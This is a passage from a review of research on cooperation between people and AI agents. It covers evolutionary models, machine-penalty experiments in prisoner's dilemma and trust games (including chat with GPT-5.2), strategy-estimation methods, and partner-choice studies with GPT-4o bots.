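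Let α be the share of machines in a very large population. For the donation game, the equations of Booker and colleagues reduce to two short conditions. With Samaritan agents, all people end up cooperating if

α > 1 − e^(−βc).

With discriminatory agents, cooperators earn αb − c more than defectors, so cooperation spreads if

α > c/b.

The condition above for Samaritans follows from Booker and colleagues' general formula, but the simplified formula they also print for this case does not. Only the condition for Samaritans depends on the intensity of selection, so changing that intensity can reverse the ranking of the two policies. With b = 2 and c = 1, the shares of machines needed for full cooperation are as follows.

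| β | Samaritan agents | Discriminatory agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 50% |
| 1 | 63% | 50% |
| 5 | 99% | 50% |

The two policies need the same share of agents when β is about 0.7. At lower values, people pay little attention to payoffs, so an example of cooperation is enough to sway them. At higher values, they notice that defectors earn more and rarely copy behavior that would lower their own payoff. Cooperation among people disappears when the share of discriminatory agents is below its threshold, but Samaritans sustain some cooperation even below theirs. At β = 1, a population with 10% Samaritans settles at about 6% cooperation among people.

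Booker and colleagues found the same reversal in calculations with 100 people. They also ran simulations on a grid and on networks with a few highly connected members, where Samaritans again produced high cooperation when β was low and only slightly held back defection when β was high. They placed the machines at random and did not test placing them in the best-connected positions.

In the model so far, people treat machines and other people alike when deciding whom to copy. *Emergence of cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's dilemma* (Moreno Lopez, 2024), the published version of the model, reports that when people can tell machines from humans, cooperation is higher if they ignore how much the machines earn. In the equations, Samaritans always earn less than defectors, so anyone who compares payoffs has a reason not to copy them. If people instead copy machines half the time regardless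 of the machines' earnings, the share of Samaritans needed at β = 5 drops from 99% to about 66%.

### A machine that makes reputations clearer

People often help strangers because of what they have seen or heard about them. Theorists call this indirect reciprocity, and it works only if people roughly agree on who deserves help. When they disagree, refusing to help a suspected cheat can damage a person's own reputation, a problem called the punishment dilemma. Suppose Carla refuses to help Dan because she thinks he is a cheat. Eve, who thinks well of Dan, sees only an unkind act and thinks less of Carla. Eve then refuses to help Carla, which looks unjustified to anyone who still likes Carla, and the disagreement spreads.

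Pires and Santos (2025), in *Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity*, modelled 100 people as adaptive players who each keep a private list of who is good and who is bad. A player always helps, never helps, or helps only those it considers good. In a fraction τ of interactions, a player meets an artificial agent with a fixed strategy. All copies of this agent share one list, as might happen with a centrally run chatbot. Drawing on research into how humans judge machines, Pires and Santos assume that people judge the agent only by whether it helped, regardless of whom it refused.

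They tested four social norms, which are rules for updating a reputation after each act. Under all four, helping someone with a good reputation counts as good and refusing to help them counts as bad. The norms differ in how they rate actions towards someone with a bad reputation.

| Norm | Helping a bad person | Refusing a bad person | Effect of a discriminating agent on cooperation | Effect on disagreement |
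|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image score | Good | Bad | Rises from a modest level | Little change |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | Rises sharply even at low τ | Falls |
| Stern judging | Bad | Good | Jumps suddenly at higher τ | Falls |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | Jumps suddenly at higher τ | Rises |

Without the agent, cooperation was close to zero under every norm except image score, even when the benefit of help was much larger than its cost. The agent changed this because it dealt directly with many people and could tell defectors from cooperators more easily. By helping cooperators and refusing defectors, it made cooperation more rewarding. It also widened the gap between the two groups' reputations among people, so human discriminators became better at choosing whom to help.

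Cooperation could rise without a fall in disagreement. Under shunning, people agreed at the start that nearly everyone was bad, so cooperation could grow only if some of them began to think better of others. Measuring success by consensus about reputations would therefore have made this improvement look like a failure.

When the agent interacted with people often enough, most of them switched to helping everyone and left the agent to choose whom to help. Pires and Santos connect this to research on delegation. This shift might also make cooperation depend on the agent, though they do not report the effect of removing it.

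Under image score and simple standing, cooperation fell as people more often met an agent that helped everyone. *The Impact of Artificial Agents in Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity* (Pires, 2025) reports that unconditional helpers also encouraged people to defect in a related model, where everyone shares the same public reputations. This seems to contradict the finding that Samaritans can work better than discriminatory agents. However, Pires and Santos assume that people never copy the machine. If we remove copying from the model of Booker and colleagues, Samaritans lose their only means of influence and cooperation dies out there too. So whether unconditional help does any good depends largely on whether people copy machines, which experiments can test.

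The machine's effect also depends on how people judge it. When Pires and Santos let people judge the machine by the same norm they applied to each other, cooperation rose under simple standing but became harder to reach under shunning. In general, the machine did more good when people judged it leniently. In the model with public reputations, machines also helped less when people had a fixed bad opinion of them, and more when that opinion was good.

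### Fairness when people and machines have fixed roles

In all the models so far except *Trust or Check*, everyone has the same role, but employers and applicants have different roles, as do sellers and customers. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026) studies such cases using the ultimatum game. A proposer offers a receiver part of a sum of money, and if the receiver rejects the offer, both get nothing. The sum is 1, and proposers offer either 0.5 or 0.1. Strict receivers accept only 0.5, while lenient ones accept either offer. The 100 human proposers and 100 human receivers copy only people and machines in their own role.

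Song and colleagues first added machines that always offer half. These machines can make human proposers fair when β is low, but they give receivers no reason to be strict, because they make the same offer to strict and lenient receivers. When β is high, they have no effect on proposers or receivers.

Machines that reject low offers worked much better. A proposer who offers a tenth keeps 0.9 if the receiver is lenient and nothing if the receiver is strict, so each strict machine makes low offers less profitable. A single strict machine was enough to make both groups fair when β was 0.1, but Song and colleagues report that it took about 58 when β was 100.

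Song and colleagues also designed a machine proposer that is given in advance what each receiver will accept and offers half only to strict receivers, so strict receivers now earn more. They report that about eight of these machines were enough at β = 100.

The payoffs support this ranking, but the exact numbers are uncertain. If all human receivers are lenient, low offers earn more than fair ones unless there are more than 80 strict machines. If all human proposers make low offers, being strict becomes more profitable only when there are more than 25 discriminating machines. Both figures are well above those that Song and colleagues report. A population can shift toward a less profitable strategy by chance, but this is extremely unlikely at β = 100. With 58 strict machines, a low offer still earns 0.07 more than a fair one, so a person would switch to fair offers only about once in 1,000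 comparisons. Someone should recalculate the two thresholds before relying on them.

Song and colleagues also varied the payoffs, the intensity of selection and the number of machines. The population was almost always fair in about 88% of the cases with unconditional machines and in about half of those with discriminating proposers. These shares are not directly comparable, because the first set included cases with up to 100 machines in each role, while the second had machines only as proposers. In the model, the discriminating proposer never misjudges a receiver. The model also leaves out the cost of building and running the machines.

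### From long-run models to short experiments

A model can show that a mechanism is sufficient to produce an effect. Pires and Santos, for example, showed that one agent with a simple rule can restore cooperation in a population that disagrees about reputations, provided that people learn as the model assumes. A model can also locate a tipping point and show what it depends on, as the condition α > c/b does for discriminatory agents. Experimenters can use these results to decide which conditions to test. A study with 10% discriminatory machines and b = 2, for instance, would be far below the threshold of 50%, so finding no effect would not count against the model.

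These models cannot show how real people learn. The imitation rule assumes that people see what others do and earn, copy one person at a time and have no expectations about the future. Real people also reason about a game, remember how a particular partner treated them and have existing opinions about AI. Even if the rule were roughly right, its most important parameter would still be unknown, because none of these papers measures β in people, and β determines whether Samaritans or discriminatory agents work better. Pires and Santos state that they ran no experiments with humans, and Han, Perret and Powers present their results as hypotheses for empirical work.

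An experiment may also be too short to show the agents' effect. Suppose discriminatory agents make up 60% of a large population, again with b = 2 and c = 1, which is enough for everyone to cooperate eventually. At β = 0.1, each person would have to reconsider their strategy about 1,100 times before cooperation rose from 10% to 90%. In an experiment of 50 rounds, with one reconsideration per round, cooperation would rise only from 10% to 12%, and the researchers would probably conclude that the machines made no difference. At β = 5, cooperation would rise from 10% to 90% in about 24 rounds.

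Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, treat this gap as a central problem. Social physics applies methods from statistical physics and evolutionary theory to the behaviour of large groups. They propose a research agenda for it with six parts:

- how cooperation, fairness and trust evolve in hybrid populations;
- how AI creates and filters culture;
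- how language models affect the way people describe and make decisions;
- how people delegate to machines;
- how people and machines differ in the way they arrive at judgements;
- how AI development and regulation influence each other.

For the first part, they ask how to connect short behavioural experiments with long-run evolutionary models, and how to model what people expect of AI. They suggest fitting models to experimental and field data, and running experiments that vary the share of AI agents, their transparency and whether they coordinate with each other.

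Han, Leibo and colleagues defend simple models, partly because experiments have found that even a few very simple bots can change how groups of people behave. But they acknowledge that the models leave out differences in how societies see machines and in the machines' form and ability. The models also leave out changes in the law, such as a new transparency requirement that could alter what people expect of an agent halfway through the process being modeled. Most models also treat machines as independent of each other, although one company may run thousands of them in its own interest.

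Fitting these models to people would require more detail than most experiments report. Many combinations of β and willingness to copy machines may produce the same cooperation rate at the end of a session. To distinguish between these combinations, researchers would have to record whose choices and earnings each participant saw before changing strategy, and whether those players were people or machines.

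## Repeated games between one person and one machine

The models in the previous section depend on how people treat a machine compared with another person. The most direct way to measure this is to pair one participant with one bot, let them play a game for money, and compare the result with pairs of people playing the same game. A bot here is any artificial player, whether it follows fixed rules, learns or runs on a language model. The machine penalty is how much less people cooperate with a machine than with a person in the same situation. Some experiments have found a large penalty, one found a penalty only in repeated play, and a recent one found none between partners who could talk.

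### A learning bot, with and without disclosure

Early studies tested whether a machine could get people to cooperate. Crandall and colleagues (2018) had people play repeated games with learning algorithms that could exchange simple, pre-written messages. According to Anwar and Georgalos, the messages roughly doubled mutual cooperation, to nearly the level between two people. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) write in *Algorithm exploitation* that the algorithms achieved this cooperation only while people thought they were playing with another person.

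Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation*, varied whether people believed their partner was a human or a bot. They recruited 698 people online, and each played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. About half had a human partner and half a bot. Within each half, the researchers told some participants the truth about their partner and told the others the opposite. This separates the effect of the partner's behavior from the effect of participants' beliefs about the partner.

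The bot ran a learning algorithm called S++, which keeps an "aspiration level", its expected payoff from a round. It sticks to its current strategy while its payoffs meet that level and tries others when they fall short. S++ tends to reward cooperation, forgive occasional lapses and punish prolonged defection.

Participants cooperated in 46% of their choices with bots and 41% with people, counting everyone regardless of what the researchers had told them. Cooperation between people declined over the game, while cooperation with the bot stayed steady. But participants who thought their partner was a bot cooperated about 10 percentage points less, a gap that lasted through all 50 rounds and cancelled the bot's advantage. Telling another 190 participants that people do better if they treat the bot like a human made no difference.

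However, the label had no statistically significant effect in the first round. The effect was significant in rounds 2 and 3, even after accounting for what the partner had already done. Anyone who stopped after one round would have reported no penalty. But the estimates are too imprecise to show that the penalty grew, because the difference between the first-round and second-round effects could be due to chance.

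Some of the later gap may also come from the bot. Its aspiration level fell as people defected, and it fell further when they knew they were playing with a bot. S++ is less likely to try for mutual cooperation at a lower aspiration level, so a participant's initial caution could make the bot less cooperative and then seem justified.

### Distrust or exploitation

People might cooperate less with a machine because they expect it to defect, or because they expect it to cooperate and feel free to take advantage. Karpus and colleagues tested these explanations in one-shot games, where fear of retaliation and concern for reputation cannot make the two motives harder to tell apart.

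Each participant played one game, with either a person or an AI, and said what they expected the partner to do. The AI cooperated as often as human players had in the same role, and the instructions described it as being developed to reason similarly to humans. In this version of the trust game, the first player could stop with 30 points each or pass the decision to the second player, who chose either 70 points each or 100 for themselves and none for the first player. Chicken resembles the prisoner's dilemma, except that defecting against a defector is the worst choice. In the stag hunt, a player who defects against a cooperator earns more points than the partner but fewer than they would have earned by cooperating.

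| Game | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with an AI | Expected a person to cooperate | Expected an AI to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, second player | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

Participants' expectations of human and AI partners did not differ significantly in any of these games, which counts against distrust as the reason they cooperated less with AI. The gap in cooperation was largest in the trust game, where the second player already knew that the first had cooperated. It was not significant in the stag hunt, where a player gains nothing by exploiting a cooperator, though a wish to beat the machine would have led participants to defect there too. Participants also reported guilt after exploiting a person but not after exploiting an AI.

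The results for the prisoner's dilemma and chicken are weaker than the trust game result. Karpus and colleagues used one-sided tests, which detect a difference in only one direction. With two-sided tests, both p-values would be just above the usual 5% threshold.

In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) ran the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan. They translated the original instructions and reused the data from the United States for comparison. In the prisoner's dilemma, 41% of the Japanese participants cooperated with a person and 42% with an AI. As second players in the trust game, 66% cooperated with a person and 56% with an AI, a difference that was not statistically significant.

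Those 10 points are compatible with a modest penalty in Japan, so the data do not establish that exploitation is absent there. The evidence that Japan and the United States differ is stronger. When the researchers combined the two games, the gap between human and AI partners was significantly smaller in Japan among participants who knew or expected that their partner would cooperate. Japanese participants who had exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 among Americans. Guilt may explain the difference, but the researchers collected the ratings after the game and had no prior hypothesis about them.

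### A penalty that appears only with repetition

*Exploiting the machine* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025) found that repeating a game did not protect a machine from exploitation, even though repetition lets the machine respond to a defection. In the laboratory, people played prisoner's dilemmas both once and for a fixed number of rounds, with either a person or an artificial agent that acted on behalf of a person. The data are from 2022, and the agent was not a language model.

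Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues found that people were as likely to cooperate with an artificial agent as with a person in one-shot games, but less likely to cooperate with the agent in repeated games. They also recorded what participants expected, so they could identify cases where someone defected while expecting the partner to cooperate. These cases were more common with artificial agents, even though a person was behind the agent.

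The finding about exploitation agrees with the American results, but the one-shot finding does not. Participants in the United States penalised the AI in one-shot games, while these participants did so only when the game continued. An evaluator who ran only the one-shot version would therefore have found a penalty if they copied the American experiment, but not if they copied this one.

Repetition also makes the exploitation finding harder to interpret, because defecting against a cooperative partner can now lower a player's total payoff. A participant may expect the agent to cooperate in the next round but misjudge how it will respond to a defection. To distinguish greed from this mistake, researchers would also have to ask participants what they think will happen after they defect.

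### Playing and talking with a language model

Anwar and Georgalos let participants chat with their partner in free text. In the October 2026 version of their paper, 234 participants each played seven prisoner's dilemma games with the payoffs from the first section and a continuation probability of 0.80. Most played with GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI, and the rest with another person. The groups differed in when the partners could talk.

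| Partner | Chat | Participants | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 54 | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | Once, before each game | 72 | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before every round | 54 | 85% |
| Person | Before every round | 54 | 76% |

The rates count only the participants' choices, not the AI's. One conversation before a game raised cooperation by 35 points, and further conversations during the game added less than one point. With chat before every round, people cooperated 8 points more with the AI than with a person, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051). The difference shrank to 3 points in the last three games. So there was no sign of a machine penalty when partners could talk.

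Anwar and Georgalos conclude that communication removes the penalty, but their design can't show this because no pairs of people played without chat. The only rate of cooperation between people without chat in their paper is 26%, which comes from a separate experiment by Dvorak and Fehrler (2024) with conditions less favourable to cooperation. If that rate were comparable, people would have cooperated more with the AI than with each other even without chat, and there would have been no penalty to remove.

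The group without chat often defected against a cooperative machine. GPT-5.2 opened at least 90% of games with cooperation, yet cooperation broke down in 64% of games, and the participant defected first in nearly all of these. Anwar and Georgalos compare this with the exploitation that Karpus and colleagues found in one-shot games, but in those games exploiting the machine earned more points. Here GPT-5.2 mostly played tit-for-tat. Against that strategy, a player who always defects earns an average of 105 points a game, while one who always cooperates earns 150. People who kept defecting therefore earned less money than they could have by cooperating, perhaps because they did not expect the machine to reward cooperation.

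Chat could correct such an expectation, since the AI usually said how it would play and then mostly did so. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that communication with an AI only needs to correct this expectation. Talk between people can also repair an agreement after a defection, but the AI rarely defected first, so there was less to repair. This would explain why a single conversation was enough. Participants didn't report their expectations, however, so the change in belief is inferred from their choices.

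Anwar and Georgalos found that speakers who promised to cooperate if their partner did kept their word in 94% to 98% of cases, while speakers who threatened to punish a defection did so in only half. These figures combine messages from people and GPT-5.2. In the games with chat every round, about 33% of all contributions contained a threat, but only 1.6% of the human ones did. Nearly all the threats therefore came from GPT-5.2, as did nearly all the conditional promises, so the difference in follow-through is mostly evidence about the model rather than about people.

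### How researchers infer strategies from choices

Anwar and Georgalos used strategy frequency estimation to infer what people would do if their partner defected, which cooperation rates do not show. The method, which Dal Bó and Fréchette introduced in 2011, finds the mix of strategies that would make the observed choices most likely.

The researcher first draws up a list of candidate strategies. For participant i and strategy k, let m be the number of rounds in which the participant did what the strategy prescribes, and n the number in which they did something else. If people depart from their strategy by mistake with probability ε in each round, the probability of the participant's choices under strategy k is

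Lᵢₖ = (1 − ε)ᵐ εⁿ.

Nobody knows which strategy the participant used, so the method weights these probabilities by the unknown shares π₁, π₂, … of the strategies in the population:

Lᵢ = π₁Lᵢ₁ + π₂Lᵢ₂ + ….

A computer then searches for the shares and the error rate that maximise the sum of ln Lᵢ over all participants.

Suppose a participant defects only in the third round, right after the partner's only defection. Four candidate strategies compare as follows, assuming an error rate of 10% and writing C for cooperate and D for defect.

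| | Choices in rounds 1 to 5 | Matches | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | C D C C C | | |
| Participant | C C D C C | | |
| Tit-for-tat | C C D C C | 5 | 0.590 |
| Always cooperate | C C C C C | 4 | 0.066 |
| Grim trigger | C C D D D | 3 | 0.007 |
| Always defect | D D D D D | 1 | 0.0001 |

If all four strategies were equally common beforehand, there is an 89% probability that this participant is playing tit-for-tat. If both players had cooperated in every round, tit-for-tat, always cooperate and grim trigger would have been equally probable, because they differ only after a defection.

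Anwar and Georgalos used six candidate strategies: the four above, win-stay-lose-shift, and a trigger strategy that punishes a defection for two rounds. The last row of the table below gives the share of rounds that followed a defection in the same game.

| Estimated share of participants | AI, no chat | AI, one chat per game | AI, chat every round | Person, chat every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
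| Always defect | 40% | 2% | 6% | 5% |
| Always cooperate | 6% | 14% | 40% | 15% |
| Tit-for-tat | 9% | 8% | 0% | 40% |
| Grim trigger | 40% | 56% | 12% | 28% |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 5% | 12% | 21% | 8% |
| Two-round punishment | 0% | 8% | 21% | 5% |
| Rounds after a defection | 46.5% | 15.8% | 16.1% | 28.5% |

Chat's clearest effect was on unconditional defection, which fell from 40% of participants without chat to 2% in one group with chat and 6% in the other. The group without chat had the most rounds after a defection, so its estimates are based on the most data.

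Anwar and Georgalos also conclude that people reciprocate with a human partner but cooperate unconditionally with an AI. The estimates strongly support only the first claim. Tit-for-tat was 39.5 percentage points more common with a human partner, a highly significant difference. Unconditional cooperation was 25.5 points more common with the AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −1 to 52. GPT-5.2 also seldom defected first, so people who would have punished a defection had few chances to show it. Anwar and Georgalos accept the general point and advise reading the shares as descriptions of play consistent with a strategy.

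The list of candidates matters too, because the method can only find strategies that are on it. Dvorak and Fehrler used 24 candidates. Anwar and Georgalos chose six common ones to avoid fitting noise in short games. They also tried other combinations and kept the one that fitted best overall.

Participants may also still be learning the game. *Inferring Strategies from Observations in Long Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Experiments* (2022) examined games between people and found that experiments of fewer than 25 rounds mostly capture this learning phase. Anwar and Georgalos's participants played 30 rounds, divided among seven games. A strategy estimated from all 30 may therefore be an average of early experimentation and later habits.

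### How a new comparison group changed the conclusion

In an earlier version of the paper, published in March 2026, Anwar and Georgalos said the opposite about trust, writing that people cooperate with AI "but they don't trust it the way they trust other humans". That version covered 126 participants, who all chatted with GPT-5.2 either once per game or before every round. It included no human pairs, so they took the human comparison from Dvorak and Fehrler, whose payoffs, continuation probability and number of games they had copied.

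The October version keeps both groups and adds two more, one without chat and one with human partners. The behavior of GPT-5.2's partners in the last three games looks almost the same in both versions, but the human comparison looks very different.

| Chat before every round | March version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation with the AI, last three games | 82% | 83% |
| Cooperation with a person, last three games | 99% | 80% |
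| Source of the human pairs | Dvorak and Fehrler | New participants |
| Accuracy with which human players saw each other's choices | 90% | 100% |

In March, people with human partners learned to cooperate almost fully by the last games, while people with AI partners stayed at 82%. Anwar and Georgalos took this as evidence that trust grows between people but not towards AI. The new human pairs did not reach full cooperation either. They differ from the March human pairs by 19 points, more than the 16.5-point difference between human and AI partners that supported the March conclusion.

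The March version also did not account for a difference in the rules. Dvorak and Fehrler's players saw only a signal of their partner's choice, which was correct 90% of the time, and the payoffs depended on that signal. This makes cooperation riskier. Grim trigger becomes the better plan only if at least 40% of partners play it, compared with 27% when players see each other's actual choices. The March version gave 40% for its own game as well, and the October version corrects this.

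This noise should have made the borrowed pairs cooperate less, so it cannot explain why they cooperated more. The two experiments also used different people and chats of different lengths. Either difference may have contributed, but nobody has established why the human pairs differed so much.

Other conclusions from March changed along with the comparison. In the March analysis of the last three games, most human pairs with chat every round seemed to cooperate unconditionally, while people with an AI partner seemed to use a range of strategies. In October, with all seven games and the new human pairs, unconditional cooperation is the most common strategy with the AI. The March version estimated that 40% of people with the AI used this strategy over all seven games, but only 12% of the same people over the last three. Only about 15% of rounds in the last three games followed a defection, so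 the estimates for those games were based on little information.

The March version also found fewer emotional and social messages in chats with the AI. The October version classifies messages differently. In its games with chat every round, 19% of what people wrote to the AI was social or emotional, compared with 9% of what they wrote to each other. This difference is in the opposite direction from the March result, but it is not significant.

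An experiment that compares how people treat an AI with how they treat each other therefore needs its own human pairs. Matching the payoffs and game length was not enough here. The October comparison still has weaknesses, because the human pairs joined after the first two AI groups and participants were therefore not randomly assigned between them. The AI and human groups with chat every round also differed in site and in the time allowed for chat. Comparing an AI group and a human group from the same sessions would be a stronger test.

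### Which explanations have been tested

Communication may explain why the penalty appears in some studies and not in others. Anwar and Georgalos showed that communication raises cooperation with an AI, but they did not test whether it helps more with an AI than with a person. Two other experiments compared human and AI partners who could make promises, and their results suggest that the effect depends on how the AI uses its promises.

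In *When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (2022), about 60% to 80% of participants proposed, promised and chose cooperation when their partner did the same and kept its word. The share was similar for human and AI partners. But in *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024), an experiment with 1,152 participants, AI agents had selfish, cooperative or fair personas, and only the fair agents brought cooperation up to the level found between people. They did so even though they sometimes broke promises they had made before the game, as human participants did.

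Thus, neither the ability to talk nor a cooperative character was enough to remove the penalty. This fits the exploitation that Karpus and colleagues found, since people may take advantage of a partner that seems willing to cooperate however it is treated. It fits less well with the idea that people only need an AI's actions to match its words, because the fair agents were not fully reliable. The two ideas may still be compatible if people care more about whether a partner responds to unfair treatment than about whether it keeps every promise.

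Games without a known end provide further evidence that the type of agent matters. Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) replaced human opponents with learning algorithms that either imitated people or maximised their own profit. People's cooperation depended on which kind they faced, and a theoretical threshold for cooperation predicted their choices better when the opponent maximised profit. Studies of "the machine penalty" have used very different machines, including S++, GPT-5.2 and programs that cooperate with a fixed probability, so they may be measuring different things.

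Only the comparison between Japan and the United States has tested the effect of culture directly. It used the same games and instructions in both countries, but it still compared two samples from two online platforms. It also covered only one-shot play, so it doesn't show whether Japanese participants would develop a penalty over many rounds. Culture alone can hardly explain why Anwar and Georgalos found no penalty, because they ran AI sessions in Britain, where earlier studies had found reduced cooperation with machines, according to Karpus, Shirai and colleagues.

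Nobody has tested whether the results depend on when a study was run. The Japanese data are from the summer of 2021 and those of Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues from 2022, before most people had talked to a capable chatbot. Participants who played with GPT-5.2 may have had years of experience with similar systems. A smaller penalty in recent studies could therefore reflect that experience, better agents, or the addition of chat, which all changed at about the same time. Repeating the 2021 games with the original instructions and the same simple AI would at least keep the agent and the lack of chat constant. If today's American participants still returned an AI's cooperation only a third of the time, experience with chatbots would be an unlikely explanation for the newer results.

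## Choosing between human and machine partners

In the repeated games described so far, the researchers assigned each participant a partner, and the participant had to keep playing with it. But customers can usually ask for a human adviser, try another shop's assistant or do without one. Some experiments therefore let participants choose whom to play with, and one series made people and bots compete for the same investment.

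### Partner choice as a measure

Biologists and economists treat the decision to stay with a partner or leave as evidence of what people prefer. *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022) applied this measure to AI agents. Earlier studies had mostly asked participants which agent they liked better, and people may answer to please the researcher. They have less reason to do so when the choice affects their own earnings.

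In the study that used this measure, 301 participants each played a one-minute game called Coins with one of four bots. Two players move around a small room and collect coins, and each player has their own colour of coin. A player earns 3 points for collecting any coin, but the other player gets 2 points only if the coin is the collector's own colour. Each player is therefore tempted to take every coin, although both do better if they leave each other's coins alone. McKee and colleagues trained two bots to pursue only their own points and two to pursue both players' points. They then made one bot in each pair clumsy by replacing about half of its moves. Participants rated their bot's warmth and competence, then chose whether to play another round with it or alone.

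The odds of choosing the bot again roughly doubled with each unit of perceived warmth, while perceived competence made no significant difference. The ratings also predicted the choice better than the participant's own score did. People may still have been choosing for money, because the bots that seemed warm were mostly those trained to leave the other player's coins alone. After a single minute, a judgement about the bot's intentions may predict the next round's earnings better than the last score does.

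Partner choice shows whether people come back, but not how they treat the partner when they do. In an earlier study in the same series, some participants wrote that they felt bad about taking coins from a bot that seemed too nice. Someone less scrupulous might return to such a bot because it is easy to exploit, so evaluators also need to measure the cooperation rate. McKee and colleagues also let participants choose only once, after one round, between the bot and no partner. Their design therefore can't show whether people prefer a machine to another person, or whether experience changes that preference.

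### One round of the partner-selection game

Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners*, studied both questions in three experiments with 975 people from Britain and the United States. They added a second candidate to the trust game. One player, the selector, decides whom to trust with an investment, and two candidates compete for it. A round goes as follows:

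1. The selector receives 10 points and meets two candidates, labelled A and B.
2. The selector can send the candidates a question, such as how many points they would return.
3. Each candidate replies independently. The selector and the rival candidate both see the reply.
4. The selector invests all 10 points in A, invests them in B, or keeps them.
5. Each candidate decides, without knowing the selector's choice, how many points to return if chosen.
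6. The selector states how much they expect each candidate to return, and the candidates state what they expect the selector to do.
7. The software reveals the decisions of all three players. If the selector has invested, it triples the stake to 30 points and pays out the return.

Suppose the selector invests in B, who has decided to return 18 points. The selector ends the round with 18 points, B with 12 and A with nothing. If the selector doesn't invest, they keep their 10 points and both candidates get nothing. The selector therefore gains from investing only if the chosen candidate returns more than 10 points.

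In step 5, the researchers get a return for every candidate in every round, including those the selector did not choose. In step 6, they record trust as a belief, separately from the choice in step 4. With both measurements, they can calculate the error in each selector's expectations, which the definition of trust calibration requires.

The bots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and played only as candidates. Jiang and colleagues gave each one an invented personality and the rules, but no advice on strategy.

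### Why selectors learned about kinds of partner

Each group had five selectors and ten candidates, and everyone kept the same role throughout. In hybrid groups, five of the candidates were bots. The software formed trios at random for every round and never repeated one.

In each of ten rounds, a selector dealt with two candidates from a pool of ten, so they met each candidate about twice. But the labels A and B applied only within a round, so selectors could not reliably recognise someone who had cheated them before. As in other games with stranger matching, they could still learn how much candidates usually returned, which kinds of message went with a generous return and, if the software showed who was a bot, how bots differed from people. Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues' conference paper on the first two studies, *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*,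 compares the situation to buying souvenirs at tourist spots, where the sellers change but a traveller still learns what to expect.

The three studies had six conditions, each with 15 groups.

| Study | Candidates' identities | Rounds analysed | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No bots present | 9 | 225 |
| 1 | Hidden | 9 | 150 |
| 2 | Hidden | 10 | 150 |
| 2 | Shown by icons | 10 | 150 |
| 3 | Hidden | 18 | 150 |
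| 3 | Shown by icons | 18 | 150 |

In Study 1 the researchers did not mention bots. In Studies 2 and 3 they told everyone that some candidates could be bots.

### Hidden bots got little credit for their generosity

The bots in Study 1 returned 19.1 points on average, and the people in the same groups returned 11.4. Selectors therefore nearly doubled their money when they invested in a bot but gained little when they invested in a person. The bots were also recognisable by their longer messages, which averaged 120 characters compared with 48 for people, even though their instructions limited them to one sentence. In every hybrid condition, a selector who always invested in the candidate with the longer message would have earned more than the real selectors did.

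Yet when selectors invested, they chose people 53% of the time, which is not significantly different from half. Their stated expectations explain why.

| Points per round | Selectors expected | Candidates returned | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bots | 13.7 | 19.1 | −5.4 |
| People in groups with bots | 12.8 | 11.4 | +1.4 |
| People in groups without bots | 12.8 | 12.3 | +0.5 |

Selectors expected roughly the same from both kinds of candidate. They credited people with the bots' generosity and blamed bots for people's selfishness, which Jiang and colleagues call misattribution. Most participants did suspect that bots were playing. At the end, 83% of those in hybrid groups thought at least one player had been a bot, but so did 55% of those in groups without bots.

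The error about people grew during the game, though misattribution may account for less than half of the growth. Between the first and last rounds, the return that selectors expected from people rose from 11.8 to 13.7 points, while the actual return fell from 12.9 to 9.7. Rising expectations account for 1.9 points of this 5-point shift, and lower returns account for the rest. Selectors apparently did not notice the decline, perhaps because the bots' returns hid it. In the last round, they expected to gain almost 4 points by investing in a person but would have lost a little on average.

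Selectors missed the best available option in 43% of cases with hidden bots in the group and in 32% without them. They still earned more with the bots, because even a careless investment often went to a generous bot.

### A learning model with misattribution

To test this explanation, Jiang and colleagues adapted the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a standard model of learning from feedback. After each outcome, a person's belief moves part of the way towards what happened:

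new belief = old belief + α × (return − old belief).

The learning rate α is the share of the surprise that the person takes on board. In the adapted model, the selector has one belief about people, B_h, and another about bots, B_b, and each outcome can change both. After investing in a person who returns R points, the selector updates as follows:

B_h → B_h + α_hh(R − B_h)

B_b → B_b + α_hb(R − B_h).

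After investing in a bot that returns R points, the updates are

B_b → B_b + α_bb(R − B_b)

B_h → B_h + α_bh(R − B_b).

The first letter after α stands for the partner, and the second for the belief that changes. Misattribution means that α_hb or α_bh is above zero.

Suppose, for illustration, that a selector first expects 12 points from everyone and has learning rates of 0.3 for the right kind of partner. The rates for the wrong kind are 0.2 with hidden identities and zero with icons. The selector invests in a person, a bot and another person.

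| Round | Partner and return | Hidden: belief about people | Hidden: belief about bots | Shown: belief about people | Shown: belief about bots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 1 | Person, 7 | 10.5 | 11.0 | 10.5 | 12.0 |
| 2 | Bot, 19 | 12.1 | 13.4 | 10.5 | 14.1 |
| 3 | Person, 9 | 11.2 | 12.8 | 10.1 | 14.1 |

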